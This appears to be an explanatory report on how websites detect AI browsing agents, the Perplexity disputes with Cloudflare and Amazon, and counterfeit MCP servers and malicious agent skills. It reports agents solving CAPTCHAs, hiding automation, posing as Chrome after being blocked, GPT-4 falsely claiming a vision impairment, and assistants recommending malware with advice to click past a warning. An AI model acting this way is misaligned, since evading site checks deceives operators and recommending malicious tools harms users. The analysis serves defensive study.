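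*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) describes puzzles designed to stop agents. People solved 98.8% of them, and every agent tested did far worse. Ding and colleagues object that several puzzles rely on animation or on clicking at the right moment, which still screenshots cannot convey. If they are right, part of the protection depends on agents viewing the screen through screenshots and would disappear once agents can watch it continuously.

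### reCAPTCHA on live websites

Benchmarks leave out the retries and background checks of a real CAPTCHA service. Sivakorn and Gottlieb tested an automated solver on live reCAPTCHA, including on the login pages of working websites. They used a new browser for each session, with no Google account or history, so that the solver could not benefit from a good reputation. The solver's two image-recognition models were free and ran on an ordinary laptop. It passed 463 of 500 sessions, typically in about a minute and after three puzzles.

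The same two models had solved only 58% of the nine-picture puzzles and 43.5% of the 16-square ones in the researchers' own scoring. The live rate is higher partly because reCAPTCHA offers another puzzle after a mistake, and the researchers allowed up to 20 puzzles per session. They also think reCAPTCHA allows for human ambiguity by accepting some answers that their scoring counted as wrong. The solver also hid signs of automation, so its live success rate reflects passing reCAPTCHA's browser checks as well as solving the puzzles.

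Sivakorn and Gottlieb attribute the 37 failures to reCAPTCHA's risk model, which kept serving puzzles to sessions it suspected. Sessions with only nine-picture puzzles succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for sessions in which at least half the puzzles were the 16-square type. If the solver's mistakes on the harder type caused failures, the risk model isn't the whole explanation. The other possibility is that reCAPTCHA gives that type to visitors it already distrusts.

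Claude Sonnet 5 was more accurate on stored puzzles but much slower, averaging 38 seconds for a nine-picture grid and 84 seconds for a 16-square one. Live sessions expire after about two minutes, and Claude could not finish the longer ones in time, so for now the time limit stops some agents that could otherwise solve the puzzles.

### The honeysite study

If puzzles no longer separate people from agents, a site can examine the visitor's software instead. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up ten copies of a honeysite, a website that exists only to record its visitors. One copy had no protection, and the other nine had different defences. The defences included robots.txt, a filter on user agent strings, reCAPTCHA version 3, a CAPTCHA from the company Prosopo, a program that makes the browser do a calculation before the page loads,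 and two free Cloudflare products. Two copies combined several defences.

In January and February 2026, the researchers tested six AI agents against nine defences: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT Agent, BrowserUse, Skyvern and Crawl4AI. For comparison, they also tested six older tools that download pages or run a browser from a script. OpenClaw passed all nine defences, as did Claude for Chrome running on the Sonnet 4.5 model. On Opus 4.5, Claude for Chrome found the right spot on Prosopo's CAPTCHA but failed to click it. That CAPTCHA stopped most of the other agents. ChatGPT Agent solved it but got stuck at Cloudflare's Turnstile because the browser check never finished.

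These passes happened under favourable conditions. The local tools connected from university IP addresses with a good reputation, and Cloudflare's bot blocking let even the simplest download tools through. The same tools might have failed from a rented server.

The researchers then asked whether they could recognise the visitors that the defences had let in. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to identify from a single page load whether a visit came from a person or a tool, and which tool it was. They used 80% of 1,370 recorded visits for training and the rest for testing, repeating the process ten times with different splits.

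| What the classifier could use | Visits labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Encryption options offered by the browser | 45.4% |
| Internet address and network | 59.6% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Details of the browser and machine | 93.1% |
| All of them | 99.3% |

IP addresses were a poor way to detect agents because agents on a user's machine share the user's connection, and some cloud agents connect from many networks. BrowserUse's cloud version and Skyvern each appeared on more than 30 networks, and a reputation service flagged at most about 2% of their addresses as belonging to hosting companies. ChatGPT Agent was easy to recognise, partly because it signs its requests and openly identifies itself.

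The human visits in this study came from the researchers themselves, using Chrome and Firefox on two Linux laptops. The local agents ran on the same laptops, which is a strength because the classifier couldn't use hardware to tell them from people. But two laptops capture very little of the variety among real visitors. Someone with an old phone or a privacy extension might have a more unusual fingerprint than any of the agents.

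### FP-Agent

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) also examined behaviour in *FP-Agent*. They built a website with three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum) and recorded how visitors completed them. Seven agents made 1,000 visits each: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. The human visitors, 56 undergraduates using their own computers, produced 546 recordings.

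The researchers extracted 418 browser and machine features and 50 behavioural features from each visit. People moved the pointer continuously, typed slowly and unevenly, and mostly scrolled for longer than the agents did. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, and their text appeared all at once or much faster than anyone types.

The classifier labelled each case with the name of an agent or as "human". Its performance was measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrong labels and missed cases. It scored 0.82 with browser features alone, since Atlas, Browser Use and Claude can have identical fingerprints on the same machine. It scored 0.999 with behaviour alone and 1.0 with all the features combined.

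Those scores are for tasks the classifier had already seen. When it was trained on two tasks and tested on the third, its behaviour-only score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. People use a page differently when booking a flight than when writing a forum post, and the classifier had learned some of that difference along with the difference between people and agents.

With browser features included, the score on an unseen task stayed above 0.93, but the test setup probably inflated it. As Wang and colleagues note, the agents' browser fingerprints largely reflect the machines they ran on, and each agent ran on the same few machines in training and testing. An agent on a stranger's computer would not have a fingerprint the classifier had already seen. Each student also did every task three times, so unless the researchers kept all of a student's visits in either the training set or the test set,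 the classifier was tested on some of the same students it was trained on.

The same seven agents also visited a copy of the site protected by Cloudflare's free bot controls, and only Manus was fully blocked. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of bots that identify themselves, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. *FP-Agent* detected all seven, but it used data from a thousand visits by each, and its mistakes would not have lost a business any sales.

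A site also has to decide quickly, while the visitor is still there. The full classifier needed about one minute of activity to reach its best performance, and the behaviour-only version needed about three minutes. Most of the agents finished their tasks within three minutes.

### Agents that try to hide

Neither study shows that its detector would work against an agent built to evade it. Wang and colleagues tested unmodified agents, concluded that these were not trying to evade detection, and expect an arms race. There was already a small sign that instructions can change an agent's behaviour. In the forum task, agents were told to type instead of pasting, and Claude, which normally fills in a field in one step, switched to individual keystrokes, though it still typed far too fast for a person.

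Fayolle and colleagues tested the "stealth" modes that BrowserUse and Crawl4AI advertise and found that they often made the agents easier to detect. Both agents passed reCAPTCHA version 3 in their normal mode and failed it in stealth mode. Crawl4AI's stealth mode changed some browser details but not others, producing combinations that real browsers rarely have. BrowserUse's stealth visits came from IP addresses with a bad reputation.

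Agents may still be able to hide. The classifier was trained on examples of these stealth modes, so a privately developed one would be new to it. Both teams have also published their code and data, so developers can see which features expose their agents. An agent running in its user's everyday browser has less to disguise, and the two agents that passed every defence ran on local machines.

Sites can also check how a visitor solves a puzzle. Song and colleagues retested models on eight of their puzzle types, accepting a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to 23.8%, and the highest was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 45%. The models often gave correct answers that failed this check. The check helps a site only if human visitors reliably pass it.

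### A personal agent at a phone company

Cequence also found a real agent that looked like a person. The day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September 2026, new automated traffic appeared on a major telecom carrier's website. Pogorelec reports that it grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in to customers' accounts, completed multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone), reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts, all while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

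A browser update exposed the suspicious traffic. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, because their computers updated at different times. The share of suspicious traffic using the new version went from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours, as happens when one company updates a fleet of browsers in its own data centre.

Cequence could see this only by looking at thousands of visits together, since a single customer who updates on the first day is unremarkable. The method would miss an agent that runs in each user's own browser, because those browsers update when their owners' computers do. The link to the newly launched agent is also an inference from timing, though a persuasive one.

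Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring. That seems sensible, since the agent was apparently doing what customers had asked. The next section considers whether the agent deceived the carrier by not announcing itself.

Malicious traffic can look just as ordinary. At a global consumer brand, Cequence's behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days. About 82% of them, or 2.9 million, had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. Pogorelec does not say how many genuine customers the analysis blocked by mistake. Even so, a low bot score appears to be weak evidence that a person is logging in.

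### What a pass proves, and what harder tests cost

The *TuringSpace* scores give a rough estimate of how well a puzzle separates people from agents. Suppose 1,000 people and 1,000 agents running GPT-6 Astra each try one. About 941 people and 741 agents pass, so people make up 56% of those who get through, up from 50% before the test. If everyone who fails gets one more puzzle, chosen at random, about 997 people and 933 agents pass, and the share of people drops to 52%. If the agents ran Kimi K3 instead, people would make up 75% of those who pass a single puzzle, so the test's value depends on the best model an attacker is willing to pay for.

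A puzzle can still be useful because solving it costs money. Claude Sonnet 5 used an average of 15 to 27 cents' worth of computing per reCAPTCHA puzzle, which would deter somebody who wants to make a million login attempts but would hardly matter to an agent making one purchase. Even that cost can be avoided for reCAPTCHA by using the free models in the same study.

At the carrier, passing multi-factor authentication showed that whoever was logging in had access to the customer's second factor, presumably because the customer had helped. That is good evidence that the customer consented to the login, but no evidence that a person was at the keyboard. Consent is usually what matters to a phone company worried about stolen accounts.

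Harder puzzles shift the burden onto people. At 33 seconds each, a million human visitors would spend about 9,200 hours on *TuringSpace* puzzles, and about 59,000 would fail on the first try. Those figures are based on three researchers who knew what they were being asked to do, so the public would probably be slower and fail more often. Blind visitors can't solve puzzles about rotating objects and judging depth. GPT-4's claim in 2023 that it had a vision impairment was believable because many people do have one.

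Invisible tests spare most visitors the puzzle, but their errors mainly affect unusual visitors. Someone who navigates by keyboard may never move a pointer, and a password manager fills in a form at once, much as several of the agents did. reCAPTCHA's reputation system favors people who are signed in to Google and have a long browsing history. A person with a new computer and no account gets the puzzles, as the solver did in Sivakorn and Gottlieb's experiment.

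## Whether an agent that browses as its user is an impostor

The personal agent at the phone company apparently had its users' permission to sign in, but it looked to the website like an ordinary browser. People disagree about whether such an agent is an impostor. The case against it has three premises:

- A website is entitled to know whether software is using it.
- An agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser asserts that a person is present.
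- The user's permission does not stand in for the website's.

If all three are true, the agent gains access by making a false statement that its user had no power to excuse. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser called Comet, has disputed these premises with Cloudflare and Amazon.

### Cloudflare's report on Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare, which sells websites protection against bots, accused Perplexity of hiding its identity when fetching pages. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their sites after they blocked its two declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe how Cloudflare tested the customers' claim.

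The testers bought new domains that no search engine had indexed. They barred all bots in robots.txt, added firewall rules against Perplexity's declared bots, and then asked Perplexity questions about the sites. Perplexity answered with details of the sites' content. When the firewall stopped the declared bot, requests arrived labeled as Google Chrome on a Mac. They came from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges, and the addresses and networks kept changing.

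Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day to its customers' sites from Perplexity's declared agent and another 3 to 6 million from the undeclared one. In the same test, ChatGPT, unlike Perplexity, stopped after reading robots.txt. It stopped again when the testers removed the robots.txt rule and showed it a block page instead. Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list of verified bots.

Perplexity denied the accusation in *Agents or Bots* (2025). It said that its agents fetch a page only when a user's request calls for it, and that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service it used only "occasionally", according to *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report*.

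The BrowserBase explanation could account for much of the daily count. Cloudflare says only that it identified the undeclared traffic through machine learning and network signals, so outsiders can't check whose requests it included. But the explanation accounts for little of the traffic to the test domains, which hardly anyone else had a reason to visit. If Perplexity fetched those pages through BrowserBase, it was still responsible for the requests.

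Perplexity's point about users is stronger. Cloudflare's testers had asked about the sites, so the experiment may have recorded an assistant looking something up for a user rather than a crawler collecting pages in bulk. That may be a reason to let the assistant in, but it doesn't explain why the assistant identified itself as Chrome, since ChatGPT was also answering a user's question and used its own name.

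Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the answer. A month earlier it had started letting websites charge AI companies for crawling, which works only if the companies' bots can be recognised.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's dispute with Amazon concerns Comet's Assistant, an agent that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for an item, the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating it (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

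Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a user agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block it. In its complaint, described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist*, dated October 31, 2025, Amazon accuses Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently".

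Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It called the Assistant's visits a trespass that used code instead of a lockpick. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Perplexity had already called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

On March 9, 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is being decided. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court found Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had not given any, whether or not the account holders had. This finding is a legal version of the premise about permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the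 injunction eight days later.

On August 4 a three-judge panel threw out the injunction. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The panel reasoned that the user is the one accessing Amazon, because the Assistant is "a tool, not a person" and Perplexity's servers exchange screenshots and instructions with the user's computer without entering Amazon's. McCarthy (2026) adds in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the panel worried about exposing ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

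The panel limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in these laws and to the facts before it, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as under tort law. In a footnote, the panel said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The reasoning depends on where the browser runs. The phone company's visitor apparently ran in its operator's data centre, so it would have connected to the website directly, and its operator might not be able to use Perplexity's defence.

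The panel also did not decide whether the Assistant deceives Amazon. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the fraud Amazon alleged included a failure to disclose when Comet is shopping, but the appeal depended on who was accessing the computers.

EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon's Court Order Was Waiting On* reports that Amazon asked the full court on August 18 to rehear the case, arguing that website owners would lose control over which agents enter their systems. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest request on September 10 and left the ruling in place.

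The lawsuit continued in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can show that those servers do connect to its store, the panel's main reason for siding with Perplexity would no longer hold.

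Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before. Amazon said Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. The block shows that Amazon could recognise at least some of Muse's visits without Muse identifying itself.

### How well the premises hold up

Amazon defends its claim that it has a right to know when agents use its store by comparing them to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But a store can use the same information to shut out a competitor. Perplexity argued to the Ninth Circuit, Law360 reports, that Amazon wants to protect its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. One of Amazon's complaints about Muse, that agents bypass the personalisation built into its shopping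 pages, lends this some support. Bypassing it could make shopping worse for customers, as Amazon says, but it could also make it harder for Amazon to influence what they buy.

Requiring agents to identify themselves could affect more than shopping. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) summarises a brief in which the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warn that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage public-interest journalism and research. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, grants that websites need the power to keep out hostile traffic but expects them to claim more power than they need.

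A store has good reasons to want to know when software is buying things, including preventing fraud and handling disputed orders. But this doesn't establish that it may turn away any agent it likes. A rule could require agents to identify themselves and also limit the grounds on which a dominant store may refuse them, but Amazon is asking only for the identification requirement.

There is a weaker case for treating a browser's appearance as a claim that a human is present. A user agent string identifies software, and browsers already do some tasks automatically for their users. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. The panel didn't choose between the comparisons. Amazon is right that the Assistant does more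 than autofill, but a browser's name still doesn't indicate who is operating it.

An agent that ticks a box labelled "I'm not a robot" makes a false statement rather than just staying silent about what it is, even if its user gave it permission.

An account holder might see no difference between asking an agent to buy a kettle and asking a friend. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* criticises the district court for ignoring that Comet acts as the user's delegate. But the user has also agreed to Amazon's terms, which prohibit automated tools, as The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity’s Comet agent* notes. Authorising the agent doesn't release her from that agreement.

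This premise therefore holds, at least if the terms are enforceable, but it supports a charge of breaking a promise rather than of impersonation. A tenant who sublets against the terms of the lease breaks a promise to the landlord without pretending to be anyone else. By the same reasoning, users, rather than Perplexity, may have broken Amazon's rules, and Goldman asks what legal claims Amazon might bring against those users.

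### Silence, false names and getting around a block

Impersonation occurs only when somebody is wrong about who is responsible. A broken rule or some other mistaken belief is not enough. People debating the issue often conflate three kinds of conduct that differ on this point.

| Conduct | Example | Is it impersonation? |
|---|---|---|
| Not announcing oneself | An agent buys a kettle in its user's account, at her request, without mentioning that it is an agent | No |
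| Stating a false browser name | A company's server fetches a page and claims to be Chrome on somebody's Mac | Yes, if the name hides which company is responsible |
| Changing appearance after a refusal | A company alters its agent to get past a block | Only if the new appearance points to the wrong party |

When an agent buys the kettle its user asked for, the store correctly records her as the buyer. The store may wrongly assume that she placed the order herself, but it is right about who is responsible for it. By this standard, the agent at the phone company was not an impostor, assuming its users had asked it to check their bills.

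An agent's failure to disclose that it is an agent is a bigger problem when it does something its user didn't ask for, such as ordering ten kettles instead of one. The store's records attribute the mistake to the user and don't show that another company's software made it. Delegation would put that information in the records.

A false browser name does not always mislead people about who is responsible for a visit. Chrome's user agent string contains "Mozilla" and "Safari", left over from when websites served some pages only to certain browsers, but nobody attributes a Chrome user's visit to Apple.

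In Cloudflare's test the name mattered more, because the visitor had not signed in to an account. The site's owner had refused Perplexity by name and then received requests that appeared to come from an unrelated person using Chrome. If Cloudflare's account is right, this was impersonation, because the false name concealed the operator. That holds even if a person really had asked the question, as Perplexity could reply, because the owner's rule was about Perplexity and the owner was still misled about which company was fetching the page. If the requests came from a genuine copy of Chrome in a rented cloud browser, the name was accurate, and the complaint is mainly that Perplexity didn't identify itself and used unlisted addresses.

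Changing an agent's appearance after a site has refused it is the clearest sign of bad faith, since the operator can no longer say it didn't know the site objected. But the change is impersonation only if it is meant to pass the agent off as somebody else. Amazon alleges that Perplexity's update got Comet past the barrier. If the update only removed a feature Amazon had been using to recognise the Assistant, Amazon's complaint is about trespass or breach of contract. If it made the Assistant's requests name another company's product so that Amazon would attribute them to that company, it would also be impersonation.

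## Lookalike and counterfeit tool servers

When an agent connects to a tool server, the agent and its user have to decide whether to trust the server, much as a website has to decide whether to trust a visiting agent. They often give the server passwords or tokens, so trusting the wrong server can cause serious harm.

### How an agent gets a tool server

To send email through Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses' software, a developer's assistant needs a tool server that connects the two. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) describe how such a server reaches an agent. At almost every step, the developer or her software accepts someone's identity without verifying it.

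1. She searches for a server, or asks her agent to. There is no single directory. *Exposed by Design* (2026) lists eleven kinds of places where servers turn up, including registries (public lists of tool servers), code-hosting sites and package indexes such as npm, from which developers download JavaScript programs. The publisher writes the server's name and description, so neither is evidence of who made it.
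2. She follows the registry's link to the code. Four of the six registries in Li and Gao's study store only links, nearly all of them to GitHub, the main code-hosting site. She assumes that the link still leads to the project the registry originally listed.
3. She adds the server to her assistant's settings. A server that runs on her own machine can normally do anything she can do there. For a remote server, the settings contain little more than a web address.
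4. She adds a credential, such as her Postmark token, to the same settings. The server can now use it, whether or not Postmark wrote the server.
5. The assistant asks each connected server for the names and descriptions of its tools and gives the combined list to the model, which picks a tool for each task. The assistant assumes that the descriptions are honest.
6. When the assistant restarts, it may fetch the newest version of the server. Somebody else may have written that version, or the original author may have turned dishonest.

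### Four different problems

- Typosquatting gives a hostile server a name close to a trusted one.
- A counterfeit copy reproduces a real project under another owner's account, sometimes with exactly the same name.
- A tool-name collision happens when two servers connected to one agent offer tools with the same name, and the agent runs the wrong one.
- A malicious update turns a server that used to be honest into a hostile one.

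Squatted names, counterfeit copies and colliding tool names all involve a mistake about identity that exists at installation, so a careful enough check could catch it then. A malicious update may involve no such mistake. The developer could confirm who publishes a server, read all its code and verify its signature, and every result would be correct because nobody has written the harmful code yet. If the publisher releases a bad version a month later, the account and the signature are still genuine, so repeating the identity checks wouldn't help, and the developer would have to compare the new code with the old. If a thief takes over the publisher's account and releases the update, the thief is impersonating the publisher, but the account still looks right.

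A squatted package name can differ only slightly from the real one, as two npm packages from June 2026 show. npm lets an organisation own a prefix under which nobody else can publish, and the official MCP server for the Postgres database has one. Somebody registered "mcp-server-postgres" without the prefix. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of harmful and vulnerable software, installing the package sent the machine's name to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2026-5485* (2026) describes a matching package for Supabase, a database service, which also sent the user's current folder and software versions. The Supabase package's reporting address contained the words "canary" and "log", so its author may have been a researcher counting how many people install the wrong package. An attacker could have used the same mistake to steal credentials.

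Tool server names are especially easy to squat because developers have no shared naming convention. A server for a product called Firecrawl might be "firecrawl-mcp", "mcp-firecrawl" or "firecrawl-mcp-server", and all three look official. Li and Gao found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in such additions, and 80.6% of the groups had more than one maintainer. These figures measure the potential for confusion rather than the number of attacks, since two people can honestly write servers for the same product.

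### postmark-mcp

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the first malicious MCP server researchers found in real use was an npm package called postmark-mcp. Koi, the security company that discovered it, says a developer copied the code of Postmark's genuine server from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name. The first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. Those emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos. The assistants using the package received only confirmation that each email had been sent.

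postmark-mcp was both a counterfeit copy and a malicious update. Reading the code of an early version would have revealed nothing wrong, but asking Postmark about the package would have exposed it on the first day, because Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm. Looking up the developer would have been falsely reassuring. Koi says he used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. None of this connected him to Postmark.

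Koi put the package's downloads at 1,500 a week and guessed that a fifth of those were in active use, at about 300 organisations, leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Paubox reports 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared. The two counts are compatible if the package was available for little more than a week, as two other sources suggest. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) recorded the package as malicious on September 26.

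If ThaiCERT's date is right, the developer published fifteen harmless versions in two days, rather than spending months earning trust as Koi's account suggests. Mirrors and security scanners also download new packages, so many of the downloads were probably automatic, and the number of victims may have been far below 300. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but this did not remove it from machines that already had it.

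### The Oura clone and FakeGit

Oura makes a ring that tracks its wearer's sleep. An engineer at OpenAI had written, as a project of his own, a tool server that lets an assistant read the ring's data. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes how criminals counterfeited it:

1. Around November 2025, a GitHub account published a harmless copy of the project. Four more accounts copied that copy, which made the project look popular.
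2. About a month later, a new account published a version with malware in its download and listed the earlier accounts as contributors.
3. The criminals submitted this version to public registries, including MCP Market, where it appeared among genuine servers.

The malware stole saved browser passwords, login sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys developers use to reach other machines. It ran as an ordinary program on the victim's computer, so restricting what the assistant could do with its Oura tools would not have contained it.

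Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, says the clone exposed thousands of people but gives no download count. Its evidence against the accounts is also mixed. It calls the real author's absence from the contributor list the "smoking gun", but GitHub builds that list from a project's change history, so anyone who uploads copied files as a new project leaves the original author out. Some of the accounts may belong to real people who copied the project when it was harmless. The malware in the download is much better evidence. Straiker identifies it as SmartLoader, which criminals had been spreading since at least early 2024, mostly through pirated software.

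SmartLoader soon turned up in many more fake tools. In July 2026, Island's *AgentBaiting* reported about 7,600 malicious GitHub projects from an operation it calls FakeGit. More than 800 posed as MCP servers or as skills, which are packages of instructions that teach an agent a task. One account copied an established developer's profile and used a name one character away from his. Another offered a server with 263 tools for Databricks, a data platform, but its Windows download contained no server. The attack could still work because the victim only had to run the download once.

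Island found more than 600 listings for these fakes in public registries, and some of the listings repeated the attackers' installation instructions. It also counted over 14 million downloads, but across about 200 projects from the whole operation. The three projects it names are a web-page parser, a résumé reader and an image generator. The number of people who downloaded a fake tool server is unknown.

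### How agents choose between real and fake tools

Island also tested whether AI agents would find these projects without being given a link. It asked Claude Code for a free skill that writes prompts for cinematic video, along with installation instructions. Claude searched the web and opened two projects, one genuine and one malicious. It recommended the genuine one but offered the malicious one as an alternative and repeated that project's instructions, including advice to click past a security warning. In other runs, Claude looked more closely at the malicious project and refused to recommend it.

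Gemini and ChatGPT did worse when asked instead for a free MCP server for Walmart. Gemini listed a malicious project first. ChatGPT included the same project among three options and called it the best place to start.

Island does not say how many times it ran each test, so the results show that agents can make this mistake but not how often. The agents also passed the instructions to a person instead of installing anything themselves, so the person could still notice the fraud. They may not, because a user who asks an assistant to find a tool probably expects the assistant to have checked it. An agent with permission to install software would remove this chance to catch the fraud.

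### ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent whose users get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. Skills aren't MCP servers, but users choose both in the same way, by the name and description of software written by strangers. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* notes that OpenClaw had changed its name several times and that attackers took advantage of the confusion.

In early February 2026, Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By February 16 it had found 824 among more than 10,700, so the malicious share fell from 11.9% to 7.7%. These shares don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, because one publisher can upload hundreds that hardly anybody installs. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, traced 314 malicious skills to a single publisher.

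Only 29 of the 341 skills had names that imitated a trusted one, using misspellings and variants of "clawhub". Most were named for a function, such as summarising YouTube videos or tracking wallets, and misled people more about what they did than about who made them. The impersonation often came in the setup instructions. A typical skill's documentation said the user had to install a helper program first, and in Koi's example the helper had "openclaw" in its name, as if it were part of the agent. On Macs the helper was malware that stole passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and chat sessions. On Windows it could also record keystrokes.

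ClawHub responded by scanning skills before users could download them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked between February and May. Two posed as assistants for stock traders and used nearly the same trick as the February campaign. Another was too large for many scanners to process.

A fourth skill offered financial advice and sent users to products through links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched those links from the publisher's website each time it ran, so the publisher could change the advice without releasing a new version. Scanning such a skill's files can't show what it will recommend later. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

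### What a verified name proves

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry, which is still in preview, ties every server's name to a GitHub account or an internet domain. Under the protocol's rules, a publisher who logs in through GitHub as "alice" can publish only under names that begin with "io.github.alice". A company that wants its domain in the name has to prove that it controls the domain, which it can do through DNS records or over the web, according to the registry's documentation on pkg.go.dev.

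An attacker can pass this check by buying a lookalike domain. Suppose Northpost, an email company at northpost.example, publishes its server as "example.northpost/email" (the registry writes domains backwards). An attacker buys north-post.example and asks to publish "example.north-post/email". The attacker proves control of the domain by adding a record to it, so the registry accepts the name. A developer who searches for Northpost now finds two servers, each with a verified name.

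The attacker has forged nothing. The registry has correctly established that the owner of north-post.example published the second server, but not that this owner is Northpost. The developer can find that out only if she already knows the company's domain or follows a link from its website.

Namespace rules would have helped against postmark-mcp. In the official registry, its author could have published it only under his own GitHub name or a domain he controlled, and a developer looking for Postmark's domain might have noticed that it was missing. On npm, he could use the name freely. The rules would have done less against the Oura clone. An individual wrote the original, so the real server and the fake would each have carried a private person's GitHub name rather than Oura's.

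*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, recommends that registries reserve or verify the names of popular servers. That would stop some lookalikes, but somebody would have to decide who gets each name, and two unrelated companies may both be called Northpost. *MCP-38* also warns against exempting servers labelled "local" from identity checks, because an attacker can apply that label to any server.

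Users also may not see what the official registry has verified. The registry supplies data to other marketplaces and is not meant for assistants to read directly. If a marketplace shows the developer only "Northpost email", she can't see the part of the name that the registry checked.

Requiring signed packages wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, because its author released the malicious version himself and could have signed it.

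### Checks that go out of date

Two audits measured how often a registry entry comes to refer to something different after someone has checked it. Li and Gao collected their data in mid-2025. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the official registry in August 2026.

| Audit | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | 52,539 servers in four registries that store only links | 516 links that somebody else might be able to take over (1.0%) |
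| Li and Gao | 5,659 sample configurations on the registry mcp.so | 9 contained a GitHub token, and 5 of the tokens still worked |
| Kraishan | 8,900 servers with more than one version | 40.6% changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers |
| Kraishan | The same 8,900 servers | 370 moved their remote address to a different host (4.2%) |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 servers | About 7.6% had a serious weakness, after correction for false alarms |

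For 304 of the links that Li and Gao found, the developer had renamed a GitHub account, and GitHub was redirecting visitors to the new name. If a stranger registers the old name and recreates the project there, GitHub stops redirecting, and the registry's link leads to the stranger's code. For the other 212 links, the developer had deleted the account. GitHub releases a deleted name only after 90 days, so some of those names may not have been available yet. Li and Gao did not attempt any takeovers.

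Some developers had leaked their own tokens by pasting them into the public examples that show others how to set up a server. Anyone who copied a working token could have attacked more directly, by changing the developer's code to make a legitimate server malicious.

Rewritten descriptions account for most of Kraishan's 40.6%. The 370 servers that moved to a new host matter more, because an agent that trusted the old host now sends its requests, and perhaps its credentials, somewhere else. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the agent can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show whether a tool's behavior has changed.

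At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared, so a review from the previous evening may already be out of date.

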